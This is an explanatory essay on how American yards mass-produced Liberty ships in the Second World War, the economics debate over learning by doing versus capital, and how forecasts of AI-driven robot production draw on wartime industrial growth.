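# Liberty ship production in the Second World War as a precedent for AI-driven industrial growth

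## How did American shipyards build Liberty ships so quickly?

Liberty ships were plain, steam-powered cargo ships that American yards built between 1941 and 1945 to carry Allied supplies in the Second World War. Each was about 441 feet long, carried roughly 10,000 tons and made 10 or 11 knots. The US government ordered more than 2,700 of them to a single basic design, mostly from yards that had not existed in 1940, and the average building time fell from about eight months to about six weeks. Economists have since used the programme as a standard example of the learning curve, in which labour or cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output (all units produced so far) doubles. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used American wartime production to judge how fast AI could expand the output of factories and robots.

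### A British design, redrawn

Britain needed the ships before the United States did. Submarines, mines, aircraft and surface raiders sank more than 215 merchant ships in the last four months of 1939, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 2008), a history from the American Bureau of Shipping. By early 1940 U-boats were sinking ships faster than British yards could replace them, and those yards had no free ways, the sloping berths on which workers assemble and launch hulls. In September 1940 the British government sent a mission to North America to buy 60 cargo ships. The United States had too few ways for such an order, so the December 1940 contracts covered both the ships and two new shipyards, one in Maine and one in Richmond, California. The sellers were Todd Shipyards, an established firm, and a group of construction contractors led by Henry Kaiser. Kaiser had never built a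 ship, according to an engineering series from the University of Houston.

On 3 January 1941, President Roosevelt announced a further 200 ships, this time for the American government. The job went to the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping. Its chairman, Admiral Emory Land, had argued against building slow emergency ships for American use or any new yards beyond those for the British order. In a November 1940 memorandum, he warned that anything more would bring waste and "great disappointments" over quick deliveries. Congress voted $313.5 million in February. The Commission placed the orders, paid for the ships and financed the new yards, while private companies ran the yards under contract. Gibbs & Cox, a firm of naval architects, drew the plans and bought the materials.

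The Commission's designers had sketched an alternative hull with straighter lines, which would have needed less bending of steel plates, and several shipbuilders preferred it. Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, still chose the British hull because Gibbs & Cox was already redrawing it, sailors knew how such ships behaved at sea, and the extra bending would add only slightly to the labour.

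Many small changes then simplified the design. Oil-fired boilers with straight, interchangeable tubes replaced bulky coal-fired ones. Without coal bunkers, the ship needed one deckhouse instead of two. The American Bureau of Shipping, which checks and classes ship designs, recommended cutting the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27. The first American specification left out gyro compasses, fire detectors and mechanical ventilation, though some omitted equipment was added back before delivery.

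American yards used far more drawings than British yards, which left many details to experienced workers and made only about 30% as many. For the main engine alone, the Americans expanded 80 British plans to about 550. AJOT's *Book Review* of Frederic Lane's history *Ships for Victory* links the extra detail to the use of novices, who could follow plans that spelled everything out.

### How many ships, and when

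Bourneuf puts the number of Liberty ships built at 2,710. The same figure appears in the American Bureau of Shipping's records, a 1946 Maritime Commission report and the main reference book on the ships. These were 2,580 ordinary cargo ships and 130 special versions: 62 tankers, 36 transports for boxed aircraft, 24 coal carriers and 8 tank transports. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, the economist Peter Thompson (1997) gives the same number of ordinary cargo ships but 119 special versions, for a total of 2,699.

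The number of yards differs too. Bourneuf lists 18 and Thompson 16. Two of the 18 belonged to one company in Maine, and another, Walsh-Kaiser in Rhode Island, built just 11 ships. Merging the Maine yards and dropping Walsh-Kaiser gives 16 yards and 2,699 ships. That may explain the difference, but Walsh-Kaiser built ordinary cargo ships, and Thompson's count of those is not short. The better-supported total is 2,710 ships from 18 yards.

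| Year | Liberty ships delivered | Average days from keel laying to delivery, ships completed in December |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | 236 |
| 1942 | 542 | 55 |
| 1943 | 1,295 | 42 |
| 1944 | 727 | 49 |
| 1945 | 144 | 106 (October, the last month) |

*Source: Bourneuf. The building times leave out tankers and coal carriers.*

The first yard laid its first keel on 30 April 1941 and delivered the ship on 30 December. Two years later the yards were completing 118 ships in a month. Output then fell because the Commission was moving yards to other vessels, including the faster Victory ship. Yards run by Kaiser's companies, including Walsh-Kaiser, built 832 of the ships on Bourneuf's list, a little under a third. Bethlehem-Fairfield in Baltimore, which Kaiser's companies did not run, built 384, more than any other yard.

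### One ship's path through a yard

Most yards ran in a line from the land to the water, an arrangement that Thompson likens to a conveyor belt. Steel plates and beams arrived at a storage area on the inland side. Workers in a large prefabrication area turned them into big sections of ship, such as lengths of double bottom, bulkheads and pieces of the side. Rail wagons or travelling cranes took the sections to a building way, and large revolving cranes lifted them onto the growing hull, where welders joined them. American yards also installed the engine and boilers before the launch. Once afloat, the ship moved to a nearby outfitting dock for final painting, joinery, wiring, rigging and lifeboats, and the yard handed it over on the day that work ended. Workers usually laid a new keel on the empty way within 24 hours of the launch.

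The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021) estimates that the average Liberty ship built in 1943 spent about 35 days in prefabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 at the outfitting dock. It took 574,000 hours of labour, equivalent to about 750 people working nine-hour shifts for all 85 days.

Welding made the large sections practical. To rivet a hull, workers must punch, drill and ream thousands of holes, and the parts must line up precisely before a rivet will go through. On the ground, a crew could also turn a plate to whatever angle suited the welder or the automatic welding machine, which they could not do once the plate was part of a hull. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour. However, Bethlehem-Fairfield kept rivets in the seams of its hulls, and many other yards riveted the frames to the outer plating.

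Welding caused problems during construction, in addition to the hull fractures that later appeared in the fleet. Welds shrink as they cool, so hulls tended to sag by an inch or two. Builders compensated by setting the keel blocks slightly high in the middle. At Richmond, the sun warped hulls so much during the day that workers took the final sightings for the propeller shaft between midnight and two in the morning.

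### Why the ways set the pace

A shipyard's yearly output is roughly the number of ways (the berths where hulls are built) times 365, divided by the days each hull occupies a way. A yard with 12 ways launches about 36 ships a year if each hull occupies a way for 120 days, and 146 if that time falls to 30 days. Kaiser's Oregon yard, at Portland, delivered 197 ships in 1943 from 11 ways, or about one ship per way every 20 days.

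Prefabrication shortened a ship's time on the ways by moving work elsewhere. Despite those objections to the programme, Land had told Roosevelt in a December 1940 memorandum that the number of ways now mattered much less than before, because welding would cut the time a ship spent on them. Prefabrication also let more people work on one ship at once. Only so many people fit inside a half-built hull, and Time's *Technological Revolutionist*, a wartime profile of the naval architect William Francis Gibbs, describes how builders divided the work into smaller operations and spread these across the yard. Each ship also took fewer hours of labour in total.

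Small operations were also quick to teach, which mattered because the workforce was growing so fast. American shipyards of all kinds, including naval ones, went from 168,000 workers in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Few of the recruits can have known the trade, but under Kaiser's system each learned one small part of the job instead of a whole craft. Even so, foremen were scarce. Time's *10,000 x 10,000*, a report from early in the programme, described single supervisors in charge of 10 to 15 beginners, some of whom stood about waiting for instructions.

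The same report shows that the bottleneck could move from building hulls to supplying parts. Many hulls were launched on time and then waited months for engines, pumps and electrical equipment from subcontractors. A spokesman for Kaiser's yard also complained about the steel supply: "They don't realize back East how much we need that steel."

One Liberty ship took 3,425 tons of hull steel, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. The 542 ships of 1942 needed nearly 1.9 million tons, and those of 1943 more than twice as much, while builders of warships and other munitions wanted the same metal. Many people at the time believed that the steel shortage of 1942 hurt productivity, and Thompson thinks it could account for some otherwise unexplained labour at one yard that year, but the surviving records of steel stocks are too patchy to test the idea. Monthly deliveries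 stalled, at 67 ships in September and 68 in November, before jumping to 82 in December, but nothing links that pause specifically to steel.

### Three yards compared

The fullest records come from the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles. Its first ship cost $3.8 million and its last, in 1944, cost $2.7 million. Calship can be compared with two of Kaiser's yards using Thompson's figures.

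| | Calship | Richmond No. 2 | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships built | 336 | 351 | 330 |
| Ways at peak | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Labour hours, first ship | 1,735,000 | 1,164,000 | 1,058,000 |
| Labour hours, last ship | 475,000 | 352,000 | 530,000 |
| Labour hours, lowest | 406,000 | 302,000 | 294,000 |
| Days, first ship | 273 | 159 | 253 |
| Days, last ship | 48 | 27 | 25 |
| Days, fewest | 31 | 7 (otherwise 25) | 20 |

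*Source: Thompson. Bourneuf credits Oregon with 322 ships.*

Calship started from by far the worst position and never caught up with the best Kaiser yards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics identifies the yards only by letter, but they can be matched to names using their ship counts. Its data show even better records for the Kaiser yards, with lows of 247,000 labor hours per ship at Richmond No. 2 and 219,000 at Oregon.

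The Bureau of Labor Statistics ranked experience among the most important reasons some yards did better than others, though economists have since disputed this. It also pointed to physical advantages. The best yards stood on open waste land, with room for fabricating shops right beside the slipways. They welded the whole ship, and they used 80-ton cranes where 20-ton cranes were more usual, so crews could finish an entire deckhouse on the ground before laying the keel.

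The seven-day ship in the table is the *Robert E. Peary*, the most famous Liberty ship but a poor guide to normal speed. Richmond No. 2 laid its keel at 12:00 a.m. on 8 November 1942, launched it 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes later, and had it at sea on trials after another three days. Before the keel was laid, however, welders had done nearly three quarters of the hull's welding on the ground. Workers had assembled some 250,000 parts into 97 units, and a crane then lifted one into place every 69 minutes on average. Thompson calls the exercise a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances. The yard's next-fastest ship took 25 days, and its average over 351 ships was 41 days. The *Peary* did show how little work a yard had to do on the slipway if it prepared everything else beforehand.

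### The learning curve at Calship

The usual way to summarise such a record is the formula

hours for ship *n* = hours for ship 1 × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how steeply the hours fall. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the hours by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling of cumulative output, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At Calship *n* runs from 1 to 336, which is 8.4 doublings, and hours fall from 1,735,000 to 475,000. That gives *b* = ln(1,735/475) ÷ ln(336) ≈ 0.22 and a learning rate of about 14%.

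This calculation uses only the first and last ships, so it depends heavily on which ships those happen to be. The same calculation gives 13% for Richmond No. 2 and only 8% for Oregon, whose last ship took nearly twice as many hours as its best one. Averages over groups of ten ships are steadier. The Bureau's figures for the first ten ships and for ships 291 to 300 show average hours per ship falling from 1,241,000 to 448,000 at Calship, from 1,009,000 to 275,000 at Richmond No. 2 and from 899,000 to 327,000 at Oregon. If the 5th and 295th ships stand for the two groups, the learning rates are about 16%, 20% and 16%. These rates don't explain why hours fell, because the formula would fit equally well if new cranes had caused the entire fall.

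Cost fell much more slowly than labour hours. Calship's price per ship fell from $3.8 million to $2.7 million, or about 4% per doubling, without adjusting for wartime inflation. This is partly because a yard's own labour is only part of a ship's cost. The Bureau gives $1.20 an hour as the basic rate for a first-class mechanic on the Atlantic, Gulf and Great Lakes coasts. At that wage, the labour in Calship's first ship cost about $2.1 million and in its last about $0.6 million. That saving of $1.5 million is more than the $1.1 million drop in price, so the other costs (steel, machinery, overheads) must have risen from about $1.7 million to $2.1 million.

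The estimate is crude, since helpers earned less than mechanics and night shifts cost extra. If the average wage in 1941 was nearer $1.00, non-labour costs stayed flat at about $2.1 million. Under either assumption, they did not fall along with the hours. By 1944 labour was perhaps a fifth of the price of a Calship vessel, so halving the hours again would have cut the price by only about a tenth.

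### What became of the yards

In *Why can't the US build ships?*, Brian Potter of the newsletter *Construction Physics* credits the speed above all to large-block construction, in which workers assembled components into big blocks and then welded the blocks together. He is less impressed by the economics. Average labour per Liberty ship fell from 1.1 million hours to 486,000, but British yards could build a similar ship in 336,000, which only a handful of American yards matched. The British figure covers direct labour only, so the real gap may be smaller. American wages and steel prices were also higher than British ones after the war. Potter covers the wartime programme at length in *How the US built 5,000 ships in World War II*.

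The United States came out of the war with 60% of the world's merchant tonnage, but it sold much of it off and dismantled or mothballed the emergency yards. Construction Physics' *Japan and the Birth of Modern Shipbuilding* recounts that Kaiser and Stephen Bechtel, who had both run highly efficient wartime yards, left shipbuilding. Most of the remaining American builders went back to pre-war methods. Subsidies protected them, and union rules often hindered change.

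Elmer Hann, a former superintendent at a Kaiser yard, took large-block construction to the Japanese naval shipyard at Kure while working for an American tanker owner. Japanese builders combined it with statistical quality control and detailed assembly drawings like those used by aircraft makers. By the end of the 1950s, Japan had overtaken Britain as the world's largest shipbuilder.

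## Did the yards speed up because they learned from experience?

The best available evidence suggests that the yards sped up partly because they learned from experience. Labour hours per ship fell as yards built more ships, but over the same months the yards were finishing their own buildings, installing bigger cranes and switching to faster welding machines. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall came from experience and how much from equipment, and the surviving records aren't enough to separate the two cleanly.

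### The case for experience

The idea that the yards sped up by learning from experience goes back to *Productivity Changes in Selected Wartime Shipbuilding Programs* (Searle 1946), a government study that first appeared in December 1945. According to Thompson's summary of the results, labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24% with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output.

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate experience from the other things that raise output. He pooled monthly figures from 15 yards and fitted the equation

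output = *A* × e^(*λt*) × *W*^*α* × *L*^*β* × *Z*^*γ*

where *W* is the number of ways in use, *L* is hours worked, *Z* is the yard's cumulative output and *t* is calendar time. The exponent *γ* measures the effect of experience, and it averaged 0.23 over six versions of the calculation. With ways and hours held constant, a yard that had doubled its cumulative output produced 11 to 34% more. That is the same as 10 to 25% fewer hours per ship, which is very close to Searle's range. Calendar time had no significant effect of its own, so what seemed to matter was building ships and not the passing of months. Rapping urged "extreme caution" in reading these results, a warning that later writers mostly ignored.

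Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of economic growth, wrote in 1993 that he knew of no better evidence on how productivity changes on the job. He praised "the cleanness of the experiment". It seemed clean because many yards built one design, they started at different dates, and each yard's number of ways hardly changed. If the ships, technology and capital all stayed the same, experience was the obvious remaining explanation. In his 1997 draft, Thompson used Maritime Commission records from the National Archives to argue that all three had changed.

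### Unfinished yards and new equipment

The number of ways is a poor measure of a yard's capital. Among seven large yards, crane capacity ranged from 22 to 46 tons per way. The four more productive yards averaged 41 tons of crane capacity and 44,500 square feet of prefabrication space per way, while the three less productive ones averaged 27 tons and 27,700 square feet. One exception was Bethlehem-Fairfield, which was among the less productive yards despite having the most expensive machinery of the seven.

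The yards also added equipment over time. Economists call an increase in equipment and buildings per worker capital deepening, and counting a yard's ways leaves out nearly all of these additions. At Calship, the Commission approved $9.1 million in early 1941 for the original ways and the facilities around them, only a third of what it eventually approved. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, another $2.8 million went to prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, $1.9 million went to more welding equipment and to cranes that could lift larger sections. Other additions came to $8.2 million, and a final $4.7 million in April 1943 was mainly for converting the yard to Victory ships.

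Managers may have learned from experience what to buy. Admiral Vickery of the Maritime Commission told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson replies that the money followed unexpected orders. Calship won contracts for 109 ships on 16 January 1942 and for 60 more on 16 June, the same days the Commission approved the two expansions. This explains the timing of the spending, but not how anyone knew that cranes and prefabrication space were the right things to buy. People who had already laid 50 keels presumably had a better idea of that than they'd had in 1941.

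The yards also started building ships before their own facilities were finished. Early ships took more labour because cranes and workshops were missing. Vickery told Congress in August 1942 that a new yard needed about a year before it was "really producing". At South Portland in Maine, more than three months after the first keel was laid, only three of seven planned cranes were working, and crews were welding two of the four ships under construction largely by hand.

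Thompson had no direct measure of the delay at Calship, so he inferred when it ended from the production record. The 20th ship took 157 days from keel laying to delivery, while the 21st, begun two weeks later, took 119. He therefore attributed the entire 45% fall in labour hours per ship over the first 20 ships to the yard's completion. That fall was about three fifths of Calship's total reduction in hours per ship.

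But this is an assumption, and a learning curve predicts much the same thing. At Calship's overall learning rate of 14% per doubling, hours would fall by nearly half over the first 20 ships even in a finished yard, because more than half of the yard's doublings happen within those 20 ships. The sudden drop in building time is better evidence for the delay, since workers rarely gain much experience in two weeks. Some of the 45% was surely due to missing cranes, but a workforce that had never built a ship must also have learned something in its first year.

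### What the Calship calculation can show

For the remaining ships, Thompson related labour hours per ship to the yard's capital and total employment, after adjusting for quality and the number of shifts the yard worked. In his preferred estimate, 1% more capital cut hours per ship by 1.6%, while 1% more employment raised them by 0.6%. By the end of the programme, added capital had cut labour requirements by 70%, and the growth in employment had raised them by 30%. About 5% of the reduction remained unexplained on average, and 10% at worst. He concluded that the exercise had "left no room for learning by doing".

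That conclusion is too strong, because the equation contains no term for experience. If experience did reduce hours, its effect would have been included in the estimates for other variables, most likely capital. At Calship, cumulative output and cumulative capital spending rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to the yard, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30, and when he replaced cumulative output with capital spending, the exponent was 0.34. He took this to mean that the older studies had attributed the effect of capital to experience, but his own estimate for capital could equally reflect the effect of experience.

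His method for handling measurement error makes this worse. The capital figures were estimates, built from spending approvals and an assumed construction rate of $1 million a month. He corrected for errors in them using instruments, variables that move with true capital but affect labour hours only through it. One instrument was cumulative output, which isn't valid if experience also reduces hours directly. In that case, the method counts the benefit of experience as a benefit of capital. The estimated effect of capital rose from 1.3 to 1.7 when he introduced the instruments, although a valid correction could also have raised it.

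The effect is also suspiciously large. An exponent of 1.6 means that a yard could triple its output by doubling its equipment, with the same workforce. With the exponent of one third that economists commonly use for capital, output would rise by about 26%. Shipyards may well have been unusual, since one missing crane can hold up hundreds of people, but 1.6 is large enough to suggest that the estimate includes the effects of something besides equipment.

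Thompson took a more moderate position in the version published in 2001. He gave new estimates of how much learning contributed, where the earlier version had found no room for it, and his main point was that the estimated learning rate is sensitive to whether capital is included. He still found that the yards achieved part of the measured gain at the expense of quality.

Estimates differ on how quickly the yards lost what they had learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that 15 to 25% of a yard's knowledge disappeared every month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter essay. At that rate a yard would lose half its knowledge in about two to four months. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, fitted learning curves to archival data, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found far slower forgetting,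 and possibly none.

### The ships that cracked

If faster yards built worse ships, some of the labour they saved was not a real gain. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered at least one class I fracture, the most serious kind, which destroyed the ship or spread far enough into the main deck or hull plating to endanger it. Another 291 had suffered class II fractures, which could grow into class I. Together these ships made up about 15% of the fleet.

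The most famous fracture was that of the tanker *Schenectady*, which broke almost in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, on 16 January 1943. The water was calm, and people heard the noise at least a mile away. Thompson's draft describes the ship as a Liberty tanker, but it was a T2, a larger type that Kaiser's Swan Island yard built. Eight ordinary Liberty ships had already suffered class I fractures before the *Schenectady* broke, with much less publicity.

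Several causes combined to crack Liberty ship hulls. Much of the steel turned brittle in the cold, as the metallurgist Constance Tipper demonstrated at Cambridge. Square hatch corners concentrated stress, and cracks often began there. A crack in a welded hull can run from one plate into the next, while in a riveted hull it tends to stop at the plate's edge. When the ore carrier *Belle Isle* split across its deck in February 1943, rivets along the side seams kept it from breaking in two.

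Bad welding added to the danger. C. E. Wilson of the War Production Board toured the yards after the *Schenectady* broke and found poor supervision and some fraud. Welders could earn bonuses for fast work, and a few filled joints with loose electrodes or slugs of iron and welded over the top. At Calship, some unskilled welders had friends or relatives take their qualifying tests. The American Bureau of Shipping also pressed for speed, telling its inspectors and the yards in early 1942 that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability.

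Of Calship's 306 ordinary Liberty ships, 63 eventually fractured, 19 of them with class I damage. Allowing for years of service, Thompson estimated that the chance of a fracture in ships begun before May 1943 rose from almost zero at 1.25 million hours of direct labour to nearly one third at 350,000. The link remained when he allowed for the date and for each ship's place in the production order. Haste might explain this pattern, as might automatic welding, which spread in late 1942 and saved labour but weakened some important joints. Brittle steel and square hatch corners can't easily explain it, because they affected ships across the fleet.

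The Maritime Commission's investigators ordered design changes in early 1943, and builders strengthened the hatch corners and added riveted seams to stop cracks from spreading. For a ship that took 350,000 hours of direct labour to build, the changes cut the estimated risk of cracking from about one third to one tenth.

Even so, adjusting for quality removes very little of the productivity gain. Thompson assumed that a class I fracture took 150,000 hours to repair and put the ship out of service for two months, and that a class II fracture took 50,000 hours and one month. With Calship's mix of fractures, this comes to roughly 100,000 hours per damaged ship. A one-in-three risk of fracture adds about 33,000 hours to the expected total for each ship, while Calship had cut the labour per ship by more than 1.2 million hours. Thompson's figures are guesses, but even much higher ones would leave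 most of the gain intact. The estimate covers only labour and lost service, not the danger to the crews.

### Evidence from other wartime products

One yard's record can't show whether experience sped up production, because the yard's equipment grew along with its experience. Most studies of learning curves have a similar problem. Output usually grows steadily, so cumulative output closely tracks time, and the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of general technical progress. Lower prices also attract more buyers, so falling costs can cause high output as well as result from it.

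The war offered a way round both difficulties, because military needs drove demand and output rose and fell sharply. Ford's M-20 armoured car is a good example. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the labour per vehicle kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, assembled data on hundreds of such products and fitted

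cost = constant × *Z*^(−*b*) × e^(−*at*)

Here *b* measures the effect of cumulative output, and *a* measures a steady decline that would have happened anyway, for instance because of advances in other industries.

| Data | What it measures | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and Ford products | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
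| 523 military products | Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contracts | Price indices | 7% | 54% |

*Source: Lafond and colleagues. The learning rates are conversions of their coefficients and allow for the time trend.*

The version published in 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concludes that experience and outside progress contributed in "roughly similar proportions". That is an average, and the split varies considerably. Experience accounts for two thirds of the fall in labour hours, the measure closest to the Liberty ship studies, but 124 of the 152 labour-hour series are for aircraft and only five are for ships. The contract prices are weaker evidence for an effect of experience, which is not statistically significant once the time trend is included and disappears when each branch of the department gets its own trend.

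These results don't settle the argument over Calship either. Lafond and colleagues use an item's cumulative output as a measure of everything that grew along with its production, and they say they can't separate learning on the job from research. Their measure also can't separate out the effect of equipment that a factory bought to fill its orders. They find that a surge in orders lowers costs through some combination of practice and investment.

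Orders may also not have been independent of productivity. The Maritime Commission favoured West Coast yards for new contracts because of their outstanding record, so the fastest yards gained the most experience partly because they were fast. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found the same problem in monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants. Production lines with more experience than others had already been more productive during the previous year.

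To get around this, Ilzetzki looked only at changes in demand that came from military strategy. If all the other plants making bombers suddenly increased output, for example, he took it as a sign that the armed forces needed more bombers, not that the plant he was studying had become more efficient. Each 1% of extra demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. More capital per worker doesn't explain this, because the increase was similar when he controlled for floor space and equipment spending.

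Productivity grew most at plants with the least spare capacity. Plants that began the war running their equipment for more hours than the median plant saw 60% larger gains in output per hour and twice the gain in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). These busier plants sent about 10% of their production hours to subcontractors in the six months after demand rose, while less busy plants did not increase subcontracting. The busier plants were also more likely to replace custom building with assembly lines, although the evidence for that is only suggestive. Once Ilzetzki allowed for current production, the effect of accumulated experience faded quickly. He doesn't reject learning by doing on this basis, because current and cumulative output move too closely together to separate their effects with confidence.

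Shipyards and aircraft plants quickly got better at making a few standard products in enormous numbers, but American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. Its total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the *Economic History Review*.

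## How do arguments about AI and industry use wartime production?

Forecasts of AI-driven industrial growth mostly cite the war to show that factories can change products and multiply their output within a few years. The usual examples are aircraft, tanks and converted car plants. The main estimates do not use Liberty ships. Some estimates base the speed of growth on wartime production, while others calculate it from present-day factories without using wartime data.

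These arguments are all attempts to judge the pace of an industrial explosion. The research organisation Forethought uses that term for the rapid acceleration of physical production once AI-directed robots and factories can build more robots and factories. The pace is usually expressed as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Depending on the argument, that quantity may be the number of robots made each year, the stock of robots or the output of the whole economy.

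### Converted car factories

Arguments about AI and industry draw on the war mainly when they discuss converting existing factories. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI, AIs transform industry in about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's contributors, explains the reasoning with the example of Ford's Willow Run plant. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and experience building and staffing factories. Superintelligent AIs would bring their own talent, and according to the post, investors and governments would give them the rest.

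*AI 2027* then assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what took three years in the 1940s. Wartime production is evidence for the three-year figure but not for the reduction to one year, and the post's author admits to being sceptical of that reduction.

For the number of robots, the post cites a January 2025 estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of machinery, the weight of about 1.7 billion humanoid robots at 80 kg each. Todd assumes that converted factories would produce half as much weight in robots as they had in cars, or about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion, "perhaps in under 5 years". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman had already discussed making robots in existing factories.

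Todd also has to explain why there would be demand for a billion robots a year. He starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000, when manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 a year. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar energy, a thousandfold increase in production brings the price down to about $10,000. A humanoid contains much less material than a car, so he thinks the price could eventually reach $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay difficult to make. A robot would then cost well under $1 an hour to run, and robots might take over physical work that billions of people do.

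The calculation by weight gives the capacity of a converted car industry, but not how long the conversion would take. For the timing, Todd relies on wartime car companies having switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". Without conversion, he expects output to rise much more slowly. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings of yearly output, or 17 years if output doubles annually.

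In an online discussion of the post, one reader roughly estimated that wartime production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one or two years and then doubled about once a year. The reader inferred that robot output might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and suggested that it could reach a billion robots a year after five years. But that requires tenfold growth in all five years. Todd replied that this was a lot to ask and that wartime industry had not quite managed it.

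If robot production followed the aircraft pattern as the reader described it, it would take 14 or 15 years to reach a billion a year, not five, which is a larger gap than the exchange suggests. Growth in Liberty ship deliveries also slowed sharply after the enormous first jump, to 2.4-fold in 1943. But most of the shipyards were new, so the Liberty ship record is a better guide to building factories from scratch than to converting existing ones.

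Weight is also a doubtful measure of conversion, because a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. A commenter on Todd's post argued that the real limits would be the flow of materials, precision parts and calibration, and estimated that the scale-up would take 20 years. Todd acknowledges that some component, such as a type of sensor, could become the bottleneck, as engines and pumps did for the early Liberty ships.

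Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. That would make the five-year figure plausible, but the figure would then depend on an assumption about AI rather than on evidence from the war.

### Growth rates from past emergencies

Denain and Rivière (2026) used the war more systematically in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They assembled a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go, and compared how fast yearly output grew before and after a sudden jump in demand.

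| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 (flat) | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
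| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 (flat) | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

*Source: Denain and Rivière. The last column divides growth after the jump by growth before it.*

From the cases they consider most comparable, they conclude that such a shock speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes the extremes, rubber and drones. Liberty ships are not in the table and would fit it badly, because the type did not exist before the emergency and had no earlier growth rate.

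Denain and Rivière apply the range to a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and yearly output was doubling every six months. That trend is probably unusual, because output is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that by the end of 2027 the doubling time lengthens to about nine months and output reaches roughly 200,000 a year.

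Doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 or 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.5-fold or 5.5-fold. At those rates, 200,000 would grow to 9 million or 34 million in three years. Denain and Rivière give the result as roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The result depends on taking the acceleration from history, not the growth rate. Growth of 5.5-fold a year is faster than anything in the table. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates wartime factories reached, it would be 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030 at the rate for Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the rate for US fighters and 18 million at the rate for US tanks.

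The lower figures seem safer to rely on. The higher ones add a wartime acceleration to a trend that is already exceptionally fast and, even after the adjustment, is based on very few robots. Denain and Rivière's separate estimate, which uses factory lead times and component supplies, is also lower, and they consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible.

They leave open whether the historical cases give a guide that is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more money than any product in the table. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Even with that power and plenty of public money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

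The projection also assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build other robots, which they expect to matter only after manufacturers have deployed many capable robots. Their wartime cases therefore describe only the period leading up to an industrial explosion.

### Forethought's robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, starts where that projection stops. It combines present-day costs with learning curves from other industries, and cites neither Liberty ships nor the war.

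Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has automated cognitive work, and to pass through three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving each one advice in real time. They estimate that better individual work could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. The combined factor is 12, which they round to 10. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, atomic-scale machines do the building.

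The closest wartime parallel to the first stage is Kaiser's yards, which quickly made novices productive. But American manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war, so a large gain in favoured plants does not show that there would be the economy-wide gain Davidson and Hadshar have in mind.

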